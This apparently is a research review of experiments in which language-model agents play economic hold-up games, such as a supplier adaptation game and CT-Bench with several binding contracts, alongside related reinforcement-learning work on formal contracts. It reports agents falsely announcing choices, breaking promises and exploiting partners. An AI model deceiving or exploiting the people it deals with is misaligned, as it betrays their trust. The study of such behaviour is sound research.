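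When the researchers mixed models, some exploited others. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 points a round, while they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and remained after ten. The Llama agent's losses grew when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. As with GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B, a model's results depended heavily on how its partner treated promises, and here the model that took promises seriously scored lower.

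When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, they became more honest but no more cooperative. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. Both ordered the expensive meal in every round and earned 2 points each time.

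## Do agents invest when they can foresee being held up?

An agent that expects its partner to exploit it can refuse to make the first sacrifice, and then the partner has no promise to break. In October 2026, researchers tested two recent language models in a game where a seller could foresee hold-up. The models always invested when the contract protected the investment and never when it did not. In an earlier experiment, people often invested with much weaker protection.

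### One seller, one buyer and five contracts

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the supplier game from the first section. They told each model to maximise its own company's profit. Adapting a unit costs the seller 8 and raises the unit's value to the only buyer from 10 to 22. In one scenario, the seller can adapt a seawater treatment unit to fittings in the walls of an aquarium's tanks.

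The buyer and the seller first decide simultaneously whether to take part or sign the contract on offer. If either declines, both get 0. The seller then decides whether to adapt the unit. As in Hart and Moore's 1988 model, the buyer sees what the seller did, but no court can verify it. The five versions of the game differ in what happens next, and backward induction solves each one.

- With no contract, the buyer names a price and the seller accepts or rejects it. As before, the buyer offers 0 or 1 whatever the seller has done, so the seller doesn't adapt.
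- With a reference price, the rules add that 15 is a commonly quoted price for such units but binds nobody. The solution is the same.
- With a fixed price, the sale goes through automatically at 15. The seller would earn 15 from the plain unit and 15 − 8 = 7 from the adapted one, so it wouldn't adapt. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign.
- With a strict option, the buyer may buy at 15 after seeing the unit, but if it declines, the two can never trade. It buys an adapted unit, which leaves it 22 − 15 = 7, and turns down a plain one. The seller earns 7 by adapting and 0 otherwise, so it adapts.
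- With a renegotiable option, the buyer may buy at 15 or let the option lapse and name its own price. It gains 7 from an adapted unit by using the option, and about 22 by letting it lapse and offering almost nothing. The seller expects this and doesn't adapt.

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) used these numbers and every version except the reference price in an experiment with 960 people, reported in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem*. The table compares their results with the agents'. A pair counts as investing only if both parties took part and the seller adapted the unit.

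| Contract | Predicted payoffs (seller, buyer) | Pairs of people who invested | Pairs of agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 10 | 22 of 53 (41.5%) | 0 of 288 |
| Reference price | 0, 10 | – | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price | 0, 0 | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 0 of 288 |
| Strict option | 7, 7 | 50 of 55 (90.9%) | 288 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option | 0, 10 | 43 of 64 (67.2%) | 0 of 288 |

The agents played 96 scenarios drawn from 32 kinds of business, half with the original numbers and half with those numbers tripled. Investment rates were the same whether Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, or Sol sold to a copy of itself. In one game with the renegotiable option, the Opus seller explained that the buyer would let the option lapse whatever the seller did, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

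When the buyer could name the price, it always got the plain unit for almost nothing. All but two of the 864 offers were 0 or 1. Each of these games created 10 of value, whereas adapting would have created a net 14. The fixed price did worst, because no buyer signed and the two sides never traded.

The strict option created the most value, but at a price of 15 the buyer earns only 7 with it, compared with about 10 with no contract. Buyers signed it in the experiment because refusing would have given them 0, but a buyer that could trade without a contract would prefer to. For both sides to gain from the strict option, its price has to be above 10, so that the buyer turns down a plain unit, and below 12, so that the buyer keeps more than 10. At a price of 11, the seller earns 3 and the buyer 11. The price could also be higher if the seller paid the buyer to sign.

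This calculation is not in the paper, but it qualifies the paper's advice to firms. Yao and colleagues recommend a strict option priced above both the cost and the plain value, and below the adapted value. Such a price gives the seller a reason to adapt but doesn't always give the buyer a reason to sign.

### Why renegotiation defeats this contract

The strict option works only if a unit the buyer refuses then goes unused. But an adapted unit is worth 22 to the buyer, so both parties would still gain by trading after a refusal. Once the option has lapsed, the seller will accept an offer of 1, just as it would with no contract, so the buyer has no reason to pay 15 unless something prevents this second deal.

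The timing of renegotiation also matters. Göller, in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*, reports a general result, published by Watson in 2007, that contracts can achieve the most when the parties cannot renegotiate, less when they can renegotiate before going through the contract's procedure, and least when they can renegotiate afterwards. The renegotiable option has the least favourable timing, because the buyer makes its new offer after deciding not to use the option.

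The value of a contract also depends on the type of investment. In *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, Hausch and Che (1999) distinguished "selfish" investments, which benefit the investor, from "cooperative" ones, which directly benefit the partner. Adapting the unit is cooperative because it makes the unit more valuable to the buyer and does not otherwise benefit the seller. They showed that if an investment is purely cooperative and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, having a contract is no better than having none. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, Vercammen found an exception that depends on what information the buyer and the seller have.

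A selfish investment is easier to protect. Suppose the unit is always worth 22 to the buyer, and the seller can spend 8 on a machine that cuts its own production cost from 14 to 2. The investment again costs 8 and brings a gain of 12. With no contract, the buyer offers just enough to cover the production cost, so the buyer gets the whole saving and the seller doesn't invest.

If an enforceable contract obliges the buyer to pay 15 on delivery, the seller earns 15 − 14 = 1 without the machine and 15 − 2 − 8 = 5 with it, so it invests. The parties can still renegotiate, and the buyer would like to pay less. But new terms need the seller's consent, and the seller can refuse them, deliver the unit and collect 15, so its investment is safe.

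Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed that a simple fixed-price contract, backed by the usual legal remedies for breach, leads to efficient investment in some circumstances. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed that a contract giving the seller the option to deliver or not can also lead to efficient investment, provided that a court can verify delivery.

Giving the seller this right would not help in the adaptation game. If the seller could insist on delivering at 15, it would deliver the plain unit and save the 8, because its payment would be guaranteed and would be the same however useful the unit was to the buyer. The buyer's right to choose does make the payment depend on how useful the unit is, but the buyer can abuse this right if it can come back with a lower offer.

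### Why people invest anyway

The human sellers recognized the risk of renegotiation and invested less with the renegotiable option than with the strict one (67.2% against 90.9%). They still invested much more with the renegotiable option than with no contract, although the buyer was equally free to offer almost nothing in both cases. The size of this increase is uncertain because the groups were small. A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from 8 to 43 percentage points.

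A seller can have a purely selfish reason to risk adapting its unit. Suppose it expects almost nothing for a plain unit, and almost nothing for an adapted one if the buyer lets the option lapse. Adapting is still profitable on average if the chance that the buyer will use the option is above 8/15, or about 53%. It is unclear why sellers would expect so many buyers to pay 15 when those buyers could let the option lapse and offer 1.

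Hoppe and Schmitz argue that concern for the other person's payoff can't explain the increase in investment. Standard models of such concern predict the same investment with a renegotiable option as with no contract, because the buyer can set the price freely in both cases.

They suggest another explanation, based on a 2008 idea from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A contract can act as a reference point for what each party feels entitled to. A seller who has signed a contract that names a price of 15 may feel cheated by an offer of 1 and reject it. The rejection costs the seller only 1, but it costs the buyer 21. A buyer who fears such a rejection, or who also feels that 15 is the proper price, will use the option. If enough buyers do so, sellers are right to invest.

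Other experiments give this idea some support. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Erlei and Reinhold (2012) repeated a test of it in which buyers and sellers trade under more or less flexible contracts and the seller's cost is uncertain at first. They also ran a version in which the participants did not choose the type of contract. They found reference-point effects in both versions, but the participants' uncooperative behaviour differed substantially from that in the original experiment. Nobody in these games makes an investment that the other side could exploit, so the results support the general idea but do not show that it explains the investment in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment. Hoppe and Schmitz offer it only as a possible explanation.

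Yao and colleagues included the reference price as a control, to see whether merely mentioning 15 would change how the agents played. The agents didn't invest even after signing a contract that named 15, so there was no effect of the contract to explain. The same control would be more informative with people, because it could show whether they respond to the number or to having agreed on it.

### Did the agents work it out?

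The sellers might have been too pessimistic. No seller adapted the unit when the buyer could name its own price, so no buyer had a chance to reward one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore gave new buyer agents the same rules and told them that the seller had already adapted the unit.

These buyers never used the renegotiable option. They offered 0 or 1 for the adapted unit, even in the tripled scenarios, where it was worth 66. Adapting would have left sellers worse off by 7.8 to 8.0 on average, so the sellers had judged the buyers correctly. Sellers accepted tiny offers for plain units, but none received such an offer after paying to adapt one, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would then turn it down, as some people might.

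The instruction to maximise profit might also have produced the result. In a second set of 1,152 games, the researchers removed that instruction from half of the prompts. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue before deciding, since the question might have prompted sellers to do the calculation. Sellers still adapted the unit in every game with the strict option, and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract.

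So the result does not depend on that one sentence. But the prompts still described each model as a company's sales or procurement agent and listed what each outcome would earn, which leaves little doubt about the goal. The researchers also removed a selfish instruction without adding a cooperative one. In ContractSim, the catering game described earlier, models broke far fewer contracts when the prompt told them not to be the first to break one.

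A third possibility is that the models remembered from textbooks that options protect investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting under a strict option would be a mistake. In one scenario, adapting costs 8, the option price is 10, and the unit is worth 14 plain and 42 adapted. The buyer will pay 10 even for a plain unit, so a seller that adapts spends 8 for no extra revenue. A seller that adapts whenever the price covers the cost would make this mistake. In 48 games of this kind, none of the sellers adapted.

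In another scenario, adapting the unit costs the seller 30, the option price is 21, and the unit is worth 17 to the buyer if plain and 63 if adapted. Adapting would persuade the buyer to pay 21, but the seller would lose 9. The evidence is thinner for this scenario because neither side expects to earn anything from the contract and many agents refused to sign it. Only nine games reached the decision to adapt. Opus was the seller in all nine and never adapted.

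These results make it unlikely that the sellers were just repeating a stock answer. They also show how easily a strict option can fail. Adapting would have created a net gain of 20 in the first scenario and 16 in the second, but the sellers did not adapt in either case because the option price was wrong.

The agents' perfect consistency is less impressive than the number of games suggests, because the 96 scenarios are versions of one game with the same solution. The results also come from only two models, and Sol took part in every game between agents. The people in the comparison had different incentives and a different interface, but these differences would need to have a large effect to explain why 43 of 64 pairs of people invested with the renegotiable option and 0 of 288 pairs of agents did.

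The agents could not talk to each other either, and saw only each other's moves. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) in which promises and threats reduced hold-up among people. The agents might also have behaved differently if they had expected to meet again. According to *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, a fixed-price contract that is useless for a single deal of this type can become valuable when the parties trade repeatedly.

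### When the investor names the price

In theory, hold-up disappears if the party that invests also sets the price, because it can then keep the value it creates. Yao and colleagues tested this in a separate game where a computer program plays the seller. The buyer chooses one of four levels of investment, and then either the buyer or the program makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

In one scenario, a film studio can install equipment that makes a motion-capture service more valuable to it.

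| Level | Value of the service | Cost of the equipment | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 130 |
| 2 | 167.5 | 30 | 137.5 |
| 3 | 172.5 | 45 | 127.5 |

If the studio names the price, it should choose level 2 and offer 0.5, the least the program will accept, which leaves the studio 137. If the program names the price, it will charge 0.5 less than the service is worth at the level the studio has chosen. The studio then gets back only 0.5 however much it has spent, so it should choose level 0.

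Opus and Sol made the best choice in all 768 of their decisions. They invested when they could name the price and spent nothing when the program could. This game tests only whether a model can plan against an opponent that follows known rules, not how well it can predict another agent.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also avoided investing in almost every case when the program named the price. They did much worse when they named it themselves. The best possible payoff averaged 137 across the scenarios, and Haiku fell short of it by 31.8 and Luna by 88.9. Most of Luna's loss came from offering far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. When the researchers told the models which offers the program would accept, Haiku's shortfall dropped to 5.1 and Luna's to 37.2. Letting the investor set the price therefore doesn't fully solve the problem if the investor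 doesn't understand how strong its position is.

### What carries over to a bottleneck

In CT-Bench, P-Blue is like the seller because it must help first and then rely on P-Red. But unlike the seller, P-Blue loses nothing by helping in vain, so an agent that never adapts the unit as the seller might still cover P-Red's first two moves as P-Blue.

The experiment's findings on renegotiation apply more directly. Suppose P-Blue has agreed to pay P-Red 10 points if P-Blue reaches the goal. If the players can change the terms when P-Blue asks for its last cover, P-Red can withhold the cover and demand 60 points. P-Blue would score 70 before paying, so it still gains by agreeing. The original terms protect P-Blue only if P-Red cannot renegotiate them.

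Hold-up is also harder to detect when agents foresee it. No agent in these supplier games broke a promise. A buyer that lets its option lapse is using a right the contract gives it, and a seller that leaves the unit plain never promised to adapt it. A measure like CT-Bench's defection rate would be zero in all five versions. Yet each pair with no contract or a renegotiable option lost 4 of a possible 14, and each pair with a fixed price lost all 14. To find these losses, an observer would have to know which investments the agents decided not to make and what those investments would have been worth.

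## Which binding contracts make the controlling player help?

In CT-Bench, a contract that automatically paid for named tiles raised the share of games in which both players finished from 60% to 79%. A contract that rewarded a player for its partner's success barely changed this share, although the permitted rewards were large enough to give a selfish player a reason to help. A contract in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted during play, helped some models and hurt others.

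### Three contracts in CT-Bench

The players negotiate before anyone moves, and P-Red makes the first proposal. If they don't agree within eight turns, they play without a contract. If they do agree, they can still use Pay-for-Partner for any moves outside the contract.

In the tile contract, which Wyse and colleagues call Programmatic Trading, the players agree which tiles each will pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns their conversation into a list of the payer, receiver and chip colour for each tile. Both players must approve the list. When the receiver later tries to enter a listed tile, the game automatically takes the chip from the payer. A payer that has run out of that colour immediately gets a score of 0.

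Under the points contract, each player agrees to give its partner a finishing transfer of between 0 and 20 points if it reaches its own goal. The judge again writes down the terms, both players approve them, and the game moves the points at the end. P-Red can still refuse a cover, but it then gets no transfer from P-Blue if P-Blue gets stuck.

The players negotiate the natural-language contract in the same way as the tile contract, but the conversation itself is the agreement, and nobody turns it into a list. Whenever a player tries to move, the judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the partner pays automatically.

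On the example board, a tile contract can name the two blue tiles that P-Red enters first and the two red tiles that P-Blue enters on its fourth and fifth moves. P-Red then cannot refuse, so it no longer matters who receives help first, and both players score 70.

### How large must a finishing transfer be?

The points contract works only if P-Red values the transfer more than the chips it gives up. Suppose P-Blue has agreed to give P-Red t points if P-Blue finishes. On the example board, P-Red decides as follows:

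- When P-Blue asks for its last cover, P-Red scores 70 + t if it pays and 75 if it refuses. It gains by paying only if t is more than 5.
- When P-Blue asks for the cover before that, P-Red still has two covers to give. It scores 70 + t if it gives both and 80 if it gives neither, so it gains by helping only if t is more than 10.

In general, a selfish player with n covers left to give needs a transfer of more than 5n points. A transfer of 8 would fail on this board because P-Red would give the last cover but refuse the one before it.

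P-Red may also have agreed to give P-Blue some points when P-Red finishes. Once P-Red can finish alone, it will lose those points whether or not it helps, so they don't affect its decision about the covers. As a result, equal promises can seem fair but leave P-Red with no reason to help. In one negotiation on a Mutually Dependent board, GPT-4.1 proposed that each player give the other 10 points on finishing. On the example board, P-Red would then score 70 by giving both covers and 80 − 10 = 70 by refusing both. If each promised 12 points instead, P-Red would still score 70 by giving both covers, because the transfers cancel out when both players finish, but it would score only 68 by refusing.

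The limit of 20 points is high enough for every board on which a player needs help. Each player needs exactly two covers on the Mutually Dependent boards, and P-Blue never needs more than two on an Asymmetric board. Needing three would require three separate red barriers, which would use all seven red tiles and leave the long diagonal in the middle of the board entirely blue. P-Red could not then finish alone, so the board would not be Asymmetric. A transfer of between 10 and 20 points therefore always makes up for what the helper gives up. These calculations follow from the rules and do not appear in the CT-Bench paper.

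### What the contracts changed

The table gives averages across the six models under Pay-for-Partner. Normalised joint reward is the two players' total score divided by 140, the most they can score together.

| Contract | Normalised joint reward | Both players finished | Covers refused | Both beat outside option, Asymmetric boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Tile | 0.89 | 79% | 29% | 6% |
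| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 33% | 9% |

The players cannot break a tile contract, so the 29% refers only to Pay-for-Partner promises made in addition to it. The models kept these promises about as often as before, but made 38% fewer of them.

Wyse and colleagues explain that the tile contract lets players secure important tiles without relying on promises that a partner might break. If this is right, the contract should help less when players trade chips directly, because once a swap is complete, neither player has anything left to refuse. The results fit this prediction. The tile contract raised joint finishing from 65% to 71% with direct trading, and from 60% to 79% under Pay-for-Partner.

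The results for individual models suggest that broken promises are only part of the explanation. The next table gives the share of Pay-for-Partner games in which both players finished.

| Model | No contract | Tile | Points | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 80% | 65% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 95% | 94% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% | 49% | 65% |
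| LLaMA Scout | 71% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% | 28% | 29% |

LLaMA Scout's players finished together no more often with contracts, even though it had refused more than half of its promised covers without them and so had a lot to gain from automatic enforcement. GPT-4.1 had refused far fewer, but its players finished together 33 percentage points more often with contracts. Its main problem without them was that it seldom helped on Asymmetric boards at all. With tile contracts, P-Blue must have finished on more than half of the Asymmetric boards, even if both players finished on every other board. The negotiation seems to have led GPT-4.1 to offer help it would not otherwise have promised.

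The clearest case of a contract replacing trust is Qwen-3-30B's play with GPT-4.1 on the Mutually Dependent boards. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points without a contract and 48.5 with a tile contract, while Qwen-3-30B's average rose from 51.5 to 65.2. Automatic payment was less useful with a reliable partner such as Haiku 4.5, against which GPT-4.1 averaged about 70 points without a contract and about 60 with one.

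### Why did finishing transfers do so little?

At the bottleneck next to the goal, finishing transfers lowered the controlling player's defection rate from 30% to 21%. Wyse and colleagues call this reduction modest and attribute it to the player's new stake in its partner's success. But a selfish player with a large enough transfer should never refuse a cover that its partner needs to finish, so something else must explain the remaining refusals.

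The transfers may have been too small. P-Red got about 60% of the negotiated points even on Independent and Mutually Dependent boards, perhaps because it made the first offer. If the players negotiated over 20 points, P-Red would receive 12 when P-Blue finished, and P-Blue would receive 8 when P-Red finished. Twelve points would compensate P-Red for two covers, but eight would not be enough for P-Blue, which controls the last tiles on some boards.

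This cannot explain GPT-4.1's results on the Asymmetric boards. In a comparison that used only GPT-4.1, P-Red negotiated an average of 12.9 more points from P-Blue than it promised in return. The average transfer was therefore large enough to pay for two covers, the most P-Blue could need. GPT-4.1 also accepted every points contract. Yet both players beat their outside options in none of 200 Asymmetric games under Pay-for-Partner. Both players finished in 46% of GPT-4.1's games overall, which is about what one would expect if P-Blue still almost never finished on the Asymmetric boards.

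The breakdown must have come after the players signed. A points contract gives P-Red a reason to help, but the players still have to agree on particular covers, and P-Red still has to approve each payment. P-Red may not have connected the covers with its reward. The instructions could also have discouraged it from trading, because a prompt for proposing trades tells each player to check first whether it needs to trade. P-Red can finish an Asymmetric board without trading, but it would score more if it traded. Researchers could test this by adding P-Red's final score with and without each cover to the prompt.

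Some models hardly responded to the payments. Qwen-3-30B refused 94% of covers without a contract and 86% with a points contract. When GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B under points contracts, it averaged 0.1 points when it moved first and 3.9 when it moved second. An incentive protects a dependent player only if the other player acts on it, whereas automatic payment works even if the other player misunderstands the game.

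### When a judge reads the agreement

On the Mutually Dependent boards, both players finished in 46% of games with natural-language contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with tile contracts. The two kinds of contract were similar in size. Under each, the players together covered about 2.6 of the four tiles they needed per game, so they had to arrange the remaining covers through Pay-for-Partner.

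Models accepted an average of 0.7 arrangements per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 1.4 under tile contracts. When they declined to make an arrangement, 94% of their explanations under natural-language contracts cited the existing contract, compared with 74% under tile contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that natural-language contracts lead models to focus too much on the agreement they already have.

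The figures are consistent with this explanation, but they can't show why an agreement in ordinary language would have this effect. A model may overestimate what the conversation covers. A missing tile is easy to spot in a list, but a player with only the conversation may not discover it until the judge rules that a move isn't covered.

The judge could also have made mistakes. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves it approved and found three errors, all payments for tiles near the ones in the agreement. They report no error rate for the moves it rejected. A wrongful rejection would do more damage than a wrongful approval, because it could leave a player stuck, while a wrongful approval only loses the partner a chip. Still, players used about as many covered tiles under the judge as under the automatic lists, so frequent wrongful rejections are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

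Natural-language contracts helped unreliable models and hurt reliable ones. On the Mutually Dependent boards, Qwen-3-30B's average score against a copy of itself rose from 5.8 to 42.5 points, while Haiku 4.5's fell from 70.0 to 39.1 and GPT-4.1's from 60.9 to 46.8. Qwen-3-30B broke almost every promise when nothing bound it, so even an incomplete binding agreement was an improvement. Haiku 4.5 already kept nearly all its promises, so it had little to gain from the contract and apparently lost many of the informal arrangements that had worked. These averages are less certain than those for the other contracts. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times on each board instead of once, the share of games with natural-language contracts in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points.

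A tile contract also depends on a language model's interpretation, because the same judge writes the list. But the players see that interpretation before either has given anything up. In the sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, P-Red's draft left out a red tile that P-Blue had to cross, and P-Blue noticed and asked for it. If P-Blue had signed the draft, it could have been stuck even though the game carried out the terms exactly. With a natural-language contract, the players learn how the judge interprets an ambiguous promise only when one of them tries to move, which may be after the other has stopped needing help.

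### Who gained on the Asymmetric boards?

Tile contracts mainly benefited the weaker player. On the Asymmetric boards, P-Blue's average score was 68% higher with a tile contract than without one, while P-Red's did not change significantly.

In 49% of tile contracts on these boards, the players agreed to cover the same number of tiles for each other, though P-Red could have asked for more. On a six-move route, P-Red scores 70 points, plus 5 for each cover it receives and minus 5 for each cover it gives. Under an equal contract it therefore scores at most 70, which it could have scored alone. If P-Red instead covers one tile and P-Blue covers three, and P-Red has a six-move route through three blue tiles, then P-Red scores 80 and P-Blue scores 60, and both beat their outside options.

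Wyse and colleagues suggest that models overlook such deals because they have to work out the contract and a new route at once. P-Red's prompt gives it a best route, which on an Asymmetric board is entirely red, so the benefit of three blue covers is easy to miss. The points contract doesn't require P-Red to change its route. Its terms were much more unequal, and on 39% of Asymmetric boards only one player stood to receive any points. In one sample negotiation, GPT-4.1 as P-Red opened by asking for 20 points in return for nothing and settled for 18.

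The tile contract's success on these boards may therefore depend on P-Red bargaining poorly. A selfish P-Red has no reason to sign a contract that gives it only what it could get alone. Haiku 4.5 seems to have recognised this in some games. In one negotiation as P-Red, it told its partner, "I don't need to trade with you at all", and said it would help only on very favourable terms. It accepted just 54% of tile contracts across all boards. An automatic contract makes a player deliver what it agreed to, but the dependent player must still offer enough to secure that agreement.

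P-Red also bargained harder when it knew how much P-Blue needed it. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with each player's position, goal, chips and best route either visible to its partner or hidden from it. On the Asymmetric boards, P-Red negotiated a net transfer of 5.1 points when this information was hidden and 12.9 when it was visible. In tile contracts, the net transfer rose from 0.2 to 0.45 tiles, which may have been due to chance. P-Blue could save points by hiding its position, but a net gain of 5.1 points would barely compensate P-Red for one cover and would leave it almost 5 points worse off if it gave two.

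On the Mutually Dependent boards, players agreed on equal terms in 70% of tile contracts when the information was visible, compared with 95% when it was hidden. Wyse and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because the difference was not statistically significant.

### A theorem about payments

The points contract is one of several kinds of agreement that researchers have studied in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let agents voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions set in advance. Their work first appeared in 2022 as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*.

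Their main theorem concerns fully observable Markov games. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, and what happens next depends only on the current state and their actions. The game is fully observable if every agent can see that state. The theorem shows that if the agents have a sufficiently rich set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning that it achieves the highest possible total reward.

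In a rough version of the argument for two players, one player proposes a contract and the other accepts or refuses it. Suppose that a refusal leads to the same outcome whichever contract was proposed.

1. The proposer finds the plan of action that produces the highest total reward.
2. It writes a contract that makes either player pay the other a fine for departing from the plan. The fine is larger than anything a player could gain by departing, so both follow the plan once they have signed.
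3. It adds a payment that leaves the other player slightly better off than if it refused. The other player therefore accepts.
4. The proposer keeps the rest. If a contract produced less than the highest possible total, the proposer could earn more by switching to the best plan and paying the other player the same amount. It would therefore never choose a wasteful contract in equilibrium.

On an Asymmetric board in CT-Bench, the outside options are 70 for P-Red and 0 for P-Blue. If P-Red makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and can demand any payment, it keeps almost all 140 points. If P-Blue makes the proposal, it has to leave P-Red slightly more than 70 and keeps nearly 70. Both contracts are efficient, but the proposer takes nearly all the gains. CT-Bench's 20-point transfer limit stops P-Red from taking almost everything. If P-Red gives two covers and gets the maximum transfer,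 it scores 80 and P-Blue scores 60.

Later work has tried to combine efficiency with a fairer division. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2026), Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis study a principal that offers the same simple contract to agents of different types. In their simulations, a principal that cared about fairness learned contracts that equalised the agents' outcomes without reducing overall performance. A controlling player that cares only about its own score would have no reason to offer such a contract.

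Haupt and colleagues also showed that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents cannot see the whole state. But a larger set is harder to search, so they developed a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), to help agents explore it. They tested MOCA in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource. These experiments came before the language-model studies and involved agents trained specifically for each game.

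The theorem describes equilibrium play, which learning agents may never reach. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran MOCA on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting always improves a player's payoff by 1, so a contract that fines defectors 2 would be enough to make both cooperate. The MOCA agents still settled on mutual defection. Zhu and colleagues explain that, without a specially chosen set of contracts and handcrafted rules, the agents failed to find a contract that everybody would accept. They were testing a rival to MOCA, so this is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, but the models in CT-Bench also achieve less than workable contracts would allow.

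### Committing to actions instead of paying

Zhu and colleagues avoid payments because, they argue, changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. Instead, they let agents bind their own actions. Each step of their Markov Commitment Game has three stages.

1. Each agent announces the action that it proposes to take.
2. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
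3. If every agent commits, the environment makes them carry out the plan. If even one declines, all of them choose their actions freely.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma proposes to cooperate and commits only if the other has also proposed to cooperate. If either player proposes to defect or refuses to commit, the agreement fails, and both players defect and lose 2 instead of 1. Neither player can therefore gain by changing its strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

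Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one player always proposes to defect, the other cannot gain by proposing to cooperate. The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of Haupt and colleagues, under whose theorem every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient. To steer agents towards the better outcome, Zhu and colleagues gave them a learning method that accounts for how a proposal affects the other agents' willingness to commit. In one version, they also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than free choice would.

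Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when both had committed. Otherwise, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. In a grid game, two agents start at opposite ends of a line. At each step, an agent earns 1 point for every square it has advanced and loses 2 for every square the other has advanced. Agents trained in this way learned to hold back, while agents trained with the other methods did not. In a game where agents could contribute to a shared pool, groups of two to ten agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

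These commitments normally last one step, which would not help P-Blue. When P-Blue asked for its last cover, P-Red could decline to commit for the same reason it refuses to pay under Pay-for-Partner. The commitment has to begin before P-Blue gives its first cover and continue until P-Red has given its last one.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why the length of a commitment matters. In each round, two players decide whether to give way. If only one gives way, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No agreement for a single round benefits both players, because one player gains only if the other loses. But if they take turns, each gains 1 point over two rounds. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to alternate. Agents trained with the other methods earned much less.

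A CT-Bench tile contract is like one of these longer commitments because it binds each player to pay for certain moves until the end of the game. The main difference is that CT-Bench players negotiate in conversation and accept or reject a complete list, while Zhu and colleagues' agents learn over many games what to propose and when to commit.

### What these contracts assume

A contract has to depend on something the enforcer can observe. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual case in economics, where payments depend on outcomes. If luck also affects the outcome, the parties may not be able to tell which action caused it. CT-Bench avoids this difficulty because the game records every move and every chip, but its points contract records only whether a player finished, not who helped. One P-Red offered to help in return for 20 points if P-Blue reached its goal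 "with my assistance". The written contract could not include that condition, so P-Blue would have to pay even if it finished without help.

Players must also be able to pay what they promise. Economists often assume limited liability, which means that a contract can reward the party doing the work but cannot fine it. A fine for breaking an agreement does not deter an agent that has nothing to pay it with. Finishing transfers avoid this problem because P-Blue pays only after earning at least 20 points. The tile contract instead sets a payer's score to 0 if it runs out of chips. This discourages reckless promises, but the partner still doesn't get the chip it needs. It would be safer for each player to set aside the promised chips when it signs.

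The tile contract works best when the players can foresee everything that matters. On CT-Bench's fixed board they can list every tile in advance, so the benchmark can't test whether a natural-language contract handles surprises better. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do less well in more volatile environments. A fair comparison would change the colour of a tile or block a route after the players had signed. Under an exact list, a player might then have to pay for a move that no longer helped anyone. A judge interpreting a natural-language contract could consider what the players had been trying to achieve, but would also have more room to make mistakes.

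Renegotiation is another difficulty, and CT-Bench does not allow it. In *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) analyse long-term contracts that an outside authority enforces until the parties agree to replace them. A tile contract would work well under this rule if changing it required both players' consent. P-Red might ask for better terms just before P-Blue's last move, but P-Blue could refuse and still receive the chip automatically.

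P-Blue's position is weaker under a points contract, because P-Red still controls the chip and can threaten to withhold the last cover unless P-Blue promises more. If P-Blue has promised 12 points, P-Red would score 75 by carrying out the threat and 82 by helping, so a purely selfish P-Red would back down if P-Blue refused. But P-Blue would lose 58 points if it refused and P-Red carried out the threat anyway, so it might well agree to promise more. A transfer only just above the threshold weakens P-Blue's position further, since P-Red would then lose very little by carrying out the threat.

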